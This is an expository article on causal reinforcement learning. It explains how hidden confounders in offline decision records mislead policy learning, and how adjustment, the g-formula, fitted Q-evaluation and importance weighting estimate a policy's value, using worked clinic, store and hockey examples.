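# Causal reinforcement learning: how causal inference and reinforcement learning have been combined, and where the connection remains unclear

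## Markov decision processes and causal models

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. A program, called an agent, takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and tries to find a way of acting that yields as much reward as possible over time. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe causal inference as the study of the effects of interventions, which requires assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations in data. Causal reinforcement learning draws on both fields.

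Causal inference and reinforcement learning are related because an agent must predict the effects of its actions to maximize reward. But the data it learns from often come from someone else's decisions. Suppose a clinic's physicians gave a drug mostly to severely ill patients, and nobody recorded how ill each patient was. In the records, patients who took the drug do worse than patients who did not. A program that learned to prescribe from these records might classify the drug as harmful, even though it may be helping people who would otherwise have done even worse.

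### The terms of reinforcement learning

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as whatever learns and decides, and the environment as everything outside it. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of how the two interact. At each step, the environment is in some state s, and the agent takes an action a and receives a reward, whose average is R(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), where the vertical bar means "given". "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action.

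At the clinic, each step might be a monthly visit. The state would be the patient's condition that day, the action would be giving or withholding the drug, and the reward would be a health score. If last month's condition also matters, the modeller can add it to the state. Schulte and Poupart (2024) note in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that adding history to the state can in principle make any process Markov, though the number of states grows quickly.

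A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The agent's goal is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of all future rewards. A reward that arrives i steps from now is multiplied by γ^i, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

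Two functions record how good a policy is. The value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. Each determines the other, and together they make up the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summing over the next states s′

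V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q(s, a), summing over the actions a

An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Schulte and Poupart illustrate this with a sports example. A healthy attacker is close to the goal, the opposing goalkeeper is injured, and the attacker's policy is to shoot whenever healthy and close. A shot in this state is certain to score and ends the attack, so with no discounting (γ = 1) its Q-value is 1. A pass brings no immediate reward and keeps possession half the time. If possession is kept, the attacker shoots and scores on the next step. The Q-value of passing is therefore 0 + ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

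For an optimal policy, V(s′) is the largest Q-value available in s′. An agent that knows R and P can solve the resulting equations by dynamic programming, which is planning and requires no learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know R and P and has to work from data.

A bandit problem is an MDP with a single step. The name comes from slot machines. The agent picks one of several arms, sees the payout, and starts again. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information, such as a patient's age, before picking. Researchers often score bandit algorithms by regret, the reward lost by not always taking the best available action.

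In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment still runs as an MDP, but the agent receives only an observation that reveals part of the state. Memory becomes useful because earlier observations carry information about the hidden part. The agent usually maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part, updates it after every action and observation, and plans as if the belief were part of the state.

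In online learning, the agent collects data by acting in the environment, while in offline learning it has only a fixed set of records of past decisions. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy, the target policy, from data produced by another, the behaviour policy. Off-policy methods can also be online, because many online algorithms store their own experience and learn from it after their policy has changed.

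### The terms of causal inference

An MDP's transition probabilities describe what tends to follow what. A structural causal model (SCM) describes how each variable gets its value. It has four parts:

- the variables inside the model, such as treatment and recovery;
- the background variables, which come from outside it and which the learner usually cannot observe;
- one function for each inside variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and from background variables;
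- a probability distribution over the background variables.

In the clinic example, let U be severity, A the treatment and Y recovery. The model has the assignments A ← f(U) and Y ← g(A, U). Treatment depends on severity because a physician chooses it after examining the patient, and recovery depends on both treatment and severity because of the patient's biology.

A causal diagram keeps the structure of such a model and leaves out the numbers. It has a node for each inside variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first may be an input to the second's function. A dashed two-headed arrow joins two variables that may share a hidden cause. The clinic's diagram has an arrow from A to Y and a dashed arrow between them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) stresses that the missing arrows express the assumptions. Leaving out an arrow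 asserts that there is no influence, whereas drawing one only allows for the possibility.

An intervention, written do(a), replaces the function that normally sets A with the constant a and leaves every other function unchanged. The quantity P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y in the altered model. It can differ greatly from P(y | a), the probability of y among cases where a happened to occur.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a version of the clinic example that can be worked out by hand, with age in place of severity. Patients are ranked by age from 0 (youngest) to 1 (oldest). Physicians give the drug to the oldest fifth and an alternative treatment to everyone else. Patients recover on the drug if their rank is below 0.4, and on the alternative if it is below a lower cut-off, say 0.2. In the records, nobody who took the drug recovers, because they all rank above 0.8, while a quarter of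 the patients on the alternative recover (0.2 out of 0.8). The alternative therefore looks better in the records, but 40% of patients would recover if the clinic gave everyone the drug, against 20% if it gave everyone the alternative.

Age is a hidden confounder here because it influenced both the action taken and what followed but was not recorded. Whether a confounder is hidden depends on the observer. In this example, the physicians know the patients' ages, but a privacy rule withholds this information from the program that learns from the data.

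No analysis of these records could recover the figure of 40%. The records would look the same if the drug cured nobody at any age, since no younger patient took it, and then giving it to everyone would yield 0%. The effect of the drug is therefore not identified. Identification means showing that the assumptions and the distribution of the data determine a causal quantity uniquely. Bareinboim (2025) describes it as an engine that takes a question, a model and some datasets, and returns whether the question has a computable answer. Identification comes before estimation, and a million more records from the same physicians would still be consistent with both 40% and 0%. If no hidden confounder linked treatment and recovery, identification would be immediate, because P(y | do(a)) would equal P(y | a).

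Statisticians often use another notation, potential outcomes, in which Y(a) is the outcome a particular patient would have under action a, whether or not the patient received it. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two frameworks as logically equivalent, so that P(Y(a) = y) equals P(y | do(a)).

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, also use the more popular name, the "Ladder of Causation". A clinic may face a decision at each level:

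- Association, P(y | a). How many beds should the clinic reserve for patients whom its physicians have put on the drug? Physicians will go on prescribing as before, so the recovery rate among past drug patients is the right number to use.
- Intervention, P(y | do(a)). Should the clinic start giving the drug to everyone? This changes who receives it, and the old recovery rate may no longer apply.
- Counterfactual, written P(y under a | a′, y′). A patient went without the drug and did not recover. Does the clinic owe this patient compensation, on the ground that the drug would have worked? The question concerns another action in a case whose actual course is already known.

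Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, describe each level as needing more detailed information than the one below. Passive records are enough for questions of association. According to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, one can answer questions of intervention with a randomised trial or by calculating from a suitable causal network, but a counterfactual requires the functions themselves, or at least some of their properties. A trial can show that the drug raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40%, but it can't settle a counterfactual about one patient, because no one can treat the same patient both with and without the drug on the same day.

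Deng and colleagues cite a formal result to the same effect, the causal hierarchy theorem: being able to answer questions at one level almost never guarantees being able to answer them at the next. Doing so requires extra knowledge, often in the form of a causal diagram. An agent that learns online has an advantage because its own actions are interventions. Schulte and Poupart call online learning causal for this reason, but researchers still dispute how much of reinforcement learning should be called causal.

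### An MDP as a causal diagram

Any MDP, and any POMDP, can take the form of a structural causal model. The step that looks awkward is randomness, because an MDP has transition probabilities where an SCM has deterministic functions. The solution is to move the randomness into the background variables. If a patient in a given state who takes the drug stays well with probability 0.7, let the background variable U be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the function return "well" when U is below 0.7. Deng and colleagues note that a conversion of this kind is always possible and adds no constraints. Three functions then describe each step:

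Action: A ← f(S, U₁)

Reward: R ← g(S, A, U₂)

Next state: S′ ← h(S, A, U₃)

In the diagram, the state has arrows to the action, the reward and the next state, and the action has arrows to the reward and the next state. The pattern repeats at every step.

The function f is the behaviour policy, which describes how a physician, a human driver or an older program, for example, chose the recorded actions. This is the main thing the causal version adds, because the usual definition of an MDP leaves the action for the agent to choose and does not specify how the recorded actions were chosen. Deploying a new policy π means replacing f with π and leaving g and h unchanged. Researchers write this as do(π) and call it a soft intervention, since the action may still depend on the state. The intervention do(a), which sets the action to a constant whatever the state, is a special case.

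In the textbook MDP, the three background variables are independent of one another. If U₁ is related to U₂ or U₃, something unrecorded influenced both the action and its consequences, and the MDP is confounded. Bareinboim and colleagues include this possibility in their MDP diagram from the start.

Their example is a small store. The stock is full (1) or empty (0), the manager orders goods (1) or does not (0), and the day ends with a profit or without one. A hidden operating error, present on nine days out of ten, feeds into the manager's order, the day's profit and the next day's stock. With the manager in charge, the store makes a profit on one day in ten, which at γ = 0.9 comes to an expected return of 1. Now remove the manager's function and insert a policy that sets the order equal to the stock. The store makes a profit on 82% of days and the expected return rises to 8.2. (This policy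 orders goods when the store is already full, so the example is better algebra than shopkeeping.)

Someone who fitted an ordinary MDP to the manager's records would have missed the improvement. The error affects both the order and the profit, and its two effects cancel, so the average recorded profit is 0.1 after every combination of stock and order, and every action looks equally good. Yet under intervention, an order that matches the stock yields a profit 82% of the time, and one that does not match does so 18% of the time.

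Schulte and Poupart, following earlier work, treat a confounded MDP as a kind of POMDP in which the hidden variable is part of the state. The behaviour policy responded to this variable, but the learner cannot see it. The problem disappears when the behaviour policy and the learned policy use the same observations, a condition they call observation-equivalence.

### How the two fields came together

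The statistical side of this history starts in occupational health, with Robins's (1986) *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, which considered workers exposed to a harmful substance over many years. People who become disabled tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. Leaving work therefore predicts death and also determines later exposure. If earlier exposure also affects who leaves, standard analyses may underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for employment. Robins treated the study as if it were a randomised trial in which the record of each person's assigned treatment plan was missing. Applied to copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, the method showed higher mortality, both overall and from lung cancer, where standard methods had shown no such effect. In MDP terms, employment is a state that depends on past actions and affects later ones.

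Robins studied the effect of a given course of treatment, while Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, asked which course is best. A dynamic treatment regime is a policy made up of decision rules, one per time interval, that adjust treatment to a person's changing condition. The motivating case was Fast Track, a programme for children at risk of conduct disorders. Each semester a counsellor scored how well the family was functioning, and the family received 16 home visits for a score of 8 or less, 8 for a score from 9 to 16, and 4 for a higher score.

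Murphy wrote out a version of Bellman's equation for such rules and noted that the planner chooses the treatment in the equation, whereas patients in the data may have received it for reasons nobody recorded. The average response "given treatment" can therefore differ between the equation and the data, a difference that can also be written as P(y | do(a)) versus P(y | a). Murphy equated the two by adopting Robins's assumption of no unmeasured confounders, which means that, given the recorded history, the treatment a person receives at each stage is independent of that person's potential outcomes. The treatments in question must also occur in the data. According to *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025), the search for optimal regimes goes back to Murphy's paper and one by Robins in 2004, and interest in it is still growing.

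Computer scientists reached the same connection starting from reinforcement learning. In 2015 Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, added hidden confounders to the bandit problem and argued that a good agent may need observational as well as experimental data. The label "causal reinforcement learning" appeared prominently in 2020, in the abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning tutorial *Causal Reinforcement Learning*. The abstract grouped several problems under the label, including where to intervene and how to imitate a demonstrator. It also described the two disciplines as having developed with virtually no interaction, which seems a little strong, since Murphy had cited work on reinforcement learning and used Bellman's equation in 2003.

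What the label covers has remained loose. Deng and colleagues define causal reinforcement learning as an umbrella term for methods that add assumptions or prior knowledge about the causal mechanisms behind actions and their consequences, and they concede that causal modelling here is more a mindset than a specific problem. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, the book-length treatment that Bareinboim and colleagues published in June 2026, is the most systematic attempt to tighten this up. It defines a causal reinforcement learning task by four things:

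- A learning regime, which is "see" if the agent watches others act and "do" if it acts itself.
- A set of structural assumptions about the environment, for example a causal diagram.
- A policy space, which lists the actions that the agent will control and the information it will have when it chooses each one.
- A reward function.

The policy space can determine how good the best policy is. In one of their examples, a patient comes for two visits, and treatment succeeds only if the second treatment is right for the patient's condition at the first visit. That condition is equally likely to be either of two possibilities and is independent of the condition at the second visit. A policy that uses only the current condition therefore succeeds half the time, while one that also uses the condition at the first visit can always succeed.

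Several familiar problems differ only in the first two entries. Online learning uses "do" and makes no structural assumptions, because the learner can measure effects directly by experiment. Standard off-policy learning uses "see" and assumes no unmeasured confounders. Causal identification also uses "see", but replaces that assumption with a causal diagram, which may allow hidden causes in some places and rule them out in others. For a program that learns from the clinic's records, the regime is "see", and the policy space and the reward are easy to write down. The structural assumptions are harder. The physicians looked at severity, which nobody recorded, so the assumption of no unmeasured confounders is false.

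## Checking whether the data show the effects of actions

Anyone who wants to learn a policy from records needs to know whether the reward that tended to follow an action is also the reward that the action would bring about under a new policy. In symbols, the records are a safe guide when

P(reward | state, a) = P(reward | state, do(a))

and when the same equation holds for the next state. At the clinic it fails, and some numbers make clear how badly.

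### The clinic in numbers

Suppose that half of the clinic's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Physicians give the drug to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. The drug helps both groups. It raises the recovery rate from 0.3 to 0.5 among severe patients and from 0.8 to 0.9 among mild ones. For 1,000 patients, this gives:

| | Severe | Mild | Total | Recovery rate |
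|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on the drug | 450 | 50 | 500 | |
| of whom recovered | 225 | 45 | 270 | 0.54 |
| Patients without the drug | 50 | 450 | 500 | |
| of whom recovered | 15 | 360 | 375 | 0.75 |

A program that learns from the records has only the two right-hand columns, in which the drug appears to lower the recovery rate by 21 percentage points. But if the clinic gave everyone the drug, 250 of the 500 severe patients and 450 of the 500 mild ones would recover, a rate of 0.70. If it gave nobody the drug, 150 and 400 would recover, a rate of 0.55. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

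Both calculations use the same recovery rate for each kind of patient. They differ only in how they weight the two kinds:

P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, u) · P(u | a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, u) · P(u), summing over severity u

Among patients who took the drug, 90% were severe cases, so the first formula gives 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.54. Across the whole clinic, 50% were severe cases, so the second formula gives 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.70.

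Under the physicians' current practice, 645 of the 1,000 patients recover. If a program replaced the physicians and treated the recorded recovery rates as the drug's effects, it would withhold the drug from everyone, and only 550 would recover.

### When conditional probabilities are causal

In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, Schulte and Poupart (2025) use the order of events in time and what the learner can see to work out when this problem can arise.

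A reward or next state can't cause the action that came before it. If an action and a later reward are associated for some reason other than the action's effect, the reason must be a common cause. The learner can still estimate the action's effect if it observes the common cause and compares only cases in which that cause took the same value. It can't do this for common causes it doesn't observe. Observation-equivalence rules out these hidden causes because it means the learner observes everything that influenced the recorded actions.

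Formally, if the learner conditions on all the direct causes of an action, then P(y | causes, a) = P(y | causes, do(a)). The probability of a whole course of events is a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes. Intervening on the action removes only the factor P(a | causes). Once the learner has fixed both the causes and the action, that factor is the same in every term, so it cancels from P(y | causes, a). At the clinic, severe patients on the drug recover half the time whether a physician or a new policy chose the drug.

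Schulte and Poupart extend the equality from rewards and next states to Q-values, since the Bellman equation builds Q-values from the other two. None of this requires a causal diagram, as long as the learner's observations are known to include the causes of the recorded actions.

The strength of that assurance depends on where the data came from. An agent that learns online chose the actions itself, so its own inputs caused them. This remains true if it sometimes explores at random, or if it learns from stored experience, because its earlier policies used the same inputs. But those inputs include the agent's memory. If an agent acts on what it saw five steps ago, and someone later fits a model to its logs using only the current observation, the older observation becomes a hidden confounder, even though the data were collected online.

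On-policy learning is safe for a simpler reason. It evaluates the same policy that produced the data, so the average reward in the records is that policy's value. For the physicians' own policy, this is 0.645, whatever information they used to make their decisions. The average does not carry over to a different policy, even one that prescribes the drug equally often. If a program gave the drug to a random half of patients, it would prescribe it as often as the physicians do, but only 62.5% of its patients would recover.

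Offline data are also safe if everything relevant is visible to both parties. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that began its training on recorded games of Go masters. Both players in Go can see the whole board. Even here, I think the data are safe for learning a move's immediate effect, but less clearly safe for learning its effect on who wins.

The board position does not show how skilled the players are. Strong players choose different moves from weak ones and also win more often, so the share of recorded games won after a move partly reflects the skill of the players who tend to choose it.

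The remaining case is offline learning from someone who saw more than the learner does. In one of their examples, a human driver brakes on seeing the tail light of the car in front, and a program learns from drone footage that shows the cars' positions but not their lights. Schulte and Poupart's talk *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning* has a hockey version. A coach notices that a rival team scores on half of its shots from close to the goal, and tells his own players to shoot whenever they get close. They score on a quarter of these shots, and he concludes that they are worse players. But the rivals shoot only when they are healthy, and a shot goes in only if the shooter is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. The shooter and goalkeeper are each healthy half the time, independently. A rival's shot therefore succeeds with probability ½, while a shot on the coach's orders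 succeeds with probability ½ · ½ = ¼.

The error also affects longer plans. Suppose a team close to the goal shoots half the time and otherwise passes, and each pass keeps possession half the time. The chance p that the team eventually shoots satisfies p = ½ + ¼p, so p = ⅔. With the scoring rate of ½ from the records, this policy appears to be worth ⅔ · ½ = ⅓ of a goal, but with the true rate of ¼, it is worth ⅔ · ¼ = ⅙.

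The 2025 paper restates the test as whether the learning agent could execute the behaviour policy. This is better than "equivalence", because a learner that sees more than the physicians did before they prescribed can still learn the effects of their prescriptions. But the test is stricter than necessary. If the players' health affected their willingness to shoot but not their chance of scoring, the coach could ignore it, and both probabilities would be ½.

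The data also need to preserve the order of events. If the time steps are so coarse that a driver's braking and the car's own brake light fall into the same step, a learner may treat the light as part of the situation in which the driver decided to brake, even though braking turned it on. A clinic could make the same mistake by recording a blood test taken after the first dose as part of the patient's condition at the start of the visit.

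### One environment, two MDPs

Fitting an MDP to confounded records produces no error message. Bareinboim and colleagues show that one environment can yield two MDPs, both valid by the textbook definition. The observational MDP describes what follows each action while the old decision-maker is in charge, and the interventional MDP describes what follows when a new policy sets the action. In their model, the hidden causes are drawn afresh at every step, so the past helps to predict the future only through the current state and action, and both MDPs have the Markov property. Testing for that property therefore can't reveal which of the two a learner has fitted. (A hidden cause that persisted from step to step would usually leave a trace, because older records would then help to predict the next one.)

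The clinic becomes a very simple MDP if a new patient arrives at each step and there is only one state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal Q-values are:

| Action | Observational MDP | Interventional MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 7.29 | 7.00 |
| Withhold it | 7.50 | 6.85 |

Solving the observational MDP yields the policy of always withholding the drug. Its predicted return is 7.5, but its actual return is 5.5, which is lower than the physicians' 6.45 and the 7.0 from giving everyone the drug.

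Bareinboim and colleagues use the store with the hidden operating error. The two MDPs differ in their transitions as well as their rewards. An empty store that orders nothing is full the next day 10% of the time in the records, and 82% of the time under intervention. Their text suggests that the two MDPs also have different best policies, but in the observational MDP all policies tie. Every action has the same average recorded profit, so every Q-value is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. Their table lists 9 for all four values, which is also a tie, yet they call one policy optimal, which is to order only when the store is empty. Under intervention that policy is the worst available, with a return of 1.8 against 8.2 for the best, but the observational MDP gives both policies the same value.

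Their Proposition 1 shows that no analysis can recover the interventional MDP from the records if it assumes only the MDP diagram with its possible hidden causes. For any environment that fits the diagram, another also fits it and has the same recorded transition probabilities and average rewards, but responds differently to intervention.

In a hypothetical second clinic, physicians prescribe by tossing a coin, severity plays no role, and the drug really does lower the recovery rate from 0.75 to 0.54. This clinic's records have exactly the same distribution as the first clinic's, even though the best policy in one clinic is the worst in the other.

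The rival model of the store that Bareinboim and colleagues give doesn't quite match the records. After a day when the store is full and the manager orders nothing, the model gives a 90% chance that the store is full the next day, but the chance in the records is 10%. If the next day's stock instead depends on whether the store was full *and* the manager placed an order, the model matches the records everywhere. In this corrected rival model, the operating error doesn't affect profit, and every policy has a return of 1, including the one that returns 8.2 in the original store model.

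Proposition 2 is the converse, that interventional data do not determine the observational distribution. A trial at the first clinic would find recovery rates of 0.70 and 0.55, but these are not enough to deduce the rates of 0.54 and 0.75 in the physicians' records. If the physicians had prescribed at random, the records would also show 0.70 and 0.55. An agent that has experimented thoroughly may therefore still be unable to predict another agent's logs, which matters when agents pool their experience.

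These results are compatible with Schulte and Poupart's. Observation-equivalence is enough for the records to show the effects of actions, but the records alone cannot establish that it holds. Someone has to find out how the decisions were made, for example by asking the physicians what they looked at and checking whether all of it is in the records.

### Adjusting for a recorded common cause

Suppose the clinic finds its old severity scores and adds them to the records. The program can then compute the effect of the drug for each level of severity and average over the levels:

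P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, z) · P(z), summing over the values z of the recorded variables

This is called back-door adjustment. When z is severity, it is the same calculation that gave 0.70 and 0.55 above, except that every quantity now comes from the records.

Pearl's back-door criterion determines which variables can serve as z. A path in the causal diagram is any route along the arrows, regardless of their direction. A back-door path from the action to the outcome starts with an arrow *into* the action, such as drug ← severity → recovery. A set of variables satisfies the criterion if it contains nothing that the action affects and blocks every back-door path.

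Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks the path. The exception is a variable that both neighboring arrows point into, such as Z in X → Z ← W. This path carries no association unless we condition on Z. For example, if either talent or good looks can get an actor hired, then among hired actors the less talented will tend to be better looking, even if the two traits are unrelated in the population. Adjusting for more variables can therefore make an estimate worse.

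The direct causes of the action always satisfy the criterion if the records contain all of them. Schulte and Poupart's lemma covers this case, but other sets of variables may also satisfy the criterion. Suppose the physicians never examined patients themselves and prescribed from a nurse's chart, which has since been lost. The learner cannot observe the cause of the prescriptions, so observation-equivalence fails. But if a separate study recorded severity, adjusting for it blocks the path drug ← chart ← severity → recovery.

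The new policy also does not have to use the variable that the analyst adjusts for. A program might have to prescribe without a measurement of severity, perhaps because the test is too slow, but it can still learn from old records that include severity. The adjustment depends on what the records contain, while the information available at the time of decision limits which policies the program can carry out.

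The formula also requires each action to occur at each level of z. Here 10% of mild patients took the drug, so we can estimate their recovery rate on it. In the earlier version of the clinic, where only the oldest fifth received the drug, recording everyone's age would not have helped.

### Adjusting over several decisions

With a sequence of decisions, the condition has to hold at each one. Bareinboim and colleagues define "no unmeasured confounder" for this setting as requiring that the recorded history before each action contain every direct cause of that action within the model, and that any remaining influence on the action be independent of the background variables affecting the rest of the model. The graphical counterpart, the sequential back-door condition, holds when the history blocks the back-door paths from each action to later outcomes, with the new policy choosing later actions.

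If the condition holds and the relevant actions occur in the data, the value of a policy follows from the g-formula, which goes back to Robins's work on occupational exposure:

expected reward under π = Σ E[reward | all states and actions] · Π P(sᵢ | earlier states and actions) · π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The sum is over all possible histories, and the product is over the steps i. The formula keeps the recorded probabilities of states and rewards but replaces the old decision-maker's action probabilities with those of π.

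The factor P(sᵢ | earlier states and actions) is where an ordinary adjustment goes wrong. Extend the clinic to two visits. At the first, physicians give the drug to a random half of patients. Of those who receive it, 30% are severe at the second visit, against 70% of those who do not. At the second visit physicians prescribe as before, to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, and recovery depends on current severity and the second treatment at the same rates as before. The table compares three ways to estimate the recovery rate:

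| Drug given at | No adjustment | Adjusting with the overall share of severe patients | g-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both visits | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| First visit only | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Second visit only | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neither visit | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The g-formula gives the true rates. Without adjustment, treating at both visits looks worse than never treating, because severe patients were more likely to get the second dose. Ordinary adjustment averages over severity using the 50% rate of severe illness among all patients. This corrects the estimated effect of the second dose but makes the first appear useless, because the first dose works by making severe illness less likely at the second visit, and comparing equally severe patients removes that benefit. For patients treated at both visits, the g-formula instead uses the 30% rate of severe illness that follows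 a first dose, which gives 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.78.

Estimating the effect of the second dose thus requires adjusting for severity at the second visit, which is a common cause of that dose and the outcome. But severity at that visit is also affected by the first dose. Employment had the same two roles in Robins's study of smelter workers.

An unrecorded factor, such as frailty, can also bias the comparison if it affects both severity at the second visit and recovery. Because the early dose and frailty both affect severity, patients who are severe despite an early dose will tend to be frailer than patients who are severe without one. Comparing the two groups therefore makes the early dose look harmful. The g-formula remains correct in this case, as long as frailty influenced the prescriptions only through recorded severity.

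Much of reinforcement learning already makes this adjustment without calling it that. If the current state summarises everything relevant in the history, P(sᵢ | earlier states and actions) reduces to the MDP's transition probability, and evaluating the g-formula from the last step to the first gives the Bellman equation for evaluating a policy. A programmer who fits a transition model to the two-visit records and plans with it will estimate the first dose's effect correctly, provided the state includes severity.

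## Estimating a policy's value when nothing relevant is hidden

Once the clinic's records include severity, they determine the value of any policy that gives each kind of patient only treatments the physicians gave to that kind of patient. An analyst must still estimate this value from a limited number of patients, and different methods can have very different errors. The analyst can fit a model of what follows each action, reweight the recorded trajectories (each patient's whole course), combine these two methods, or reweight single steps by how often the new policy would reach them.

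The two-visit clinic is small enough to try all of this by hand. Suppose it has records of 2,000 patients, and the target policy gives the drug at both visits, which leads to a true recovery rate of 0.78. Half of the patients took the drug at the first visit. Their second visits went as follows:

| Condition at second visit | Patients | Took the drug again | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 300 | 270 | 135 |
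| Mild | 700 | 70 | 63 |

### Fitting a model or a Q-function

The most direct route is to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the records and calculate the target policy's value in the fitted model. Fitted Q-evaluation skips the transition model and fits the Q-function by repeated regression. Each round starts from the current guess, Q_old, and builds a target for every recorded step:

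target = r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q_old(s′, a′), summing over the next actions a′

The analyst then fits a new Q-function that predicts these targets from s and a, and repeats this until the Q-function converges. If the number of steps is fixed, one pass from the last step to the first is enough. At the clinic's second visit, the Q-value of the drug is 135/270 = 0.5 for severe patients and 63/70 = 0.9 for mild ones. Averaging these over everyone who took the first dose gives 0.78, the same calculation as in the g-formula.

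When there are few enough states to estimate each one separately, both methods give the same answer. With many states, the analyst has to choose a family of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks, and fitted Q-evaluation can then fail even if the family contains the true Q-function. In *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025), van der Laan and Kallus attribute this failure to the fact that regression keeps the average error small over the recorded steps, while the next round relies on the fit at steps the target policy would take. Those steps may be rare in the records, and errors there can grow from round to round.

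The usual guarantee against this is Bellman completeness, meaning that updating any function in the family gives another function in the family. Enlarging the family can break this condition, because the family must then also contain the updates of the new functions. Van der Laan and Kallus instead change the regression weights, so that steps count in proportion to how often the target policy would reach them. With exact weights, unlimited data and a suitable family, each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the final fit by at most √γ, which is about 0.95 for γ = 0.9.

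### Importance weighting

Importance weighting requires no model of the illness, but it does require the behaviour policy, written b here. The weight of a trajectory up to step t is

ρₜ = Π π(aₖ | sₖ) / b(aₖ | sₖ), multiplying over the steps k from 1 to t

and the estimated value is the average over trajectories of Σ γ^(t−1) · ρₜ · rₜ, summing over the steps t. The weight on a reward stops at step t because later actions cannot affect it. Multiplying the whole return by the final weight is also correct on average, but usually noisier.

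At the clinic, anyone who missed a dose has weight 0. A severe patient got both doses with probability 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45, so each one who did has weight 1/0.45, or about 2.2. For mild patients the probability was 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05, so the weight is 20. The weighted recoveries add up to 135/0.45 + 63/0.05 = 1,560, and dividing by 2,000 gives 0.78 again.

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This introduces some bias in small samples but usually reduces the variance.

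Analysts often have to estimate b from the records, and using this estimate can give a more accurate estimate of a policy's value than using the true b. Suppose physicians toss a coin to decide whether each of 100 severe and 100 mild patients gets the drug, and by chance 60 severe and 40 mild patients get it. Weighting each treated patient by 1/0.5, from the true probability, makes the treated group stand for 120 severe and 80 mild patients. Weighting by the observed frequencies, 1/0.6 for severe patients and 1/0.4 for mild ones, restores the correct 100 of each.

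*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves that the advantage extends to sequences of decisions. In large samples, letting the estimate of b depend on more of the history lowers the variance of importance weighting, even if the real decisions depended only on the current state. In small samples, it also increases bias.

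### Long plans and poor overlap

Suppose the behaviour policy picks one of two actions with equal probability at each step, and the target policy is a fixed 20-step plan. A recorded trajectory matches the plan with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Each matching trajectory gets a weight of 1,048,576, and every other trajectory gets 0. A hospital with 10,000 records would probably have no match, and then the estimate would be 0 whatever the plan's true value.

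*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a small example in which a firm decides each period whether to keep or replace an engine. In the data, each decision was made by a coin flip, over four periods. Only one of the twelve trajectories matches the target policy throughout. It has a weight of 16 and a return of 2.22, so weighting whole trajectories gives an estimate of 16 · 2.22 / 12 ≈ 2.97, while the true value is 2.05. The variance of the weights rises from 3 for two periods to 1,023 for ten. In 21 of 40 simulated datasets with ten periods, no trajectory matched the target policy throughout, so the weights summed to zero and the weighted importance sampling estimate was undefined.

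Overlap, which statisticians also call positivity, is the condition that every action the target policy might take also has a positive probability under the behaviour policy in the same situation. A positive probability is enough for identification, but a tiny one still produces enormous weights. Analysts often measure the damage with the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w², summing over the trajectories' weights w

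The effective sample size equals the number of trajectories if all weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single trajectory dominates. For the two-visit clinic, it is only about 136 for 2,000 patients, largely because the 70 mild patients who took both doses have 70% of the total weight.

A small effective sample size is a clear warning, but the estimate can also be badly wrong when the effective sample size is large. Suppose the earlier clinic, which gave the drug only to the oldest fifth of its patients, recorded everyone's age. When we estimate the recovery rate if everyone got the drug, each of the 200 treated patients out of 1,000 gets a weight of 1, because physicians were certain to treat them. The effective sample size is 200, but the estimated recovery rate is 0 and the true rate is 40%. The problem is visible in the average weight across all 1,000 patients, which is 0.2 when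 it should be close to 1.

Rare but enormous weights can also be missing from the sample. In Rawat's simulated home-visiting programme, the true variance of the weights is about 80,000 times larger at 64 steps than at 32. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated trajectories was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the trajectories with the enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample.

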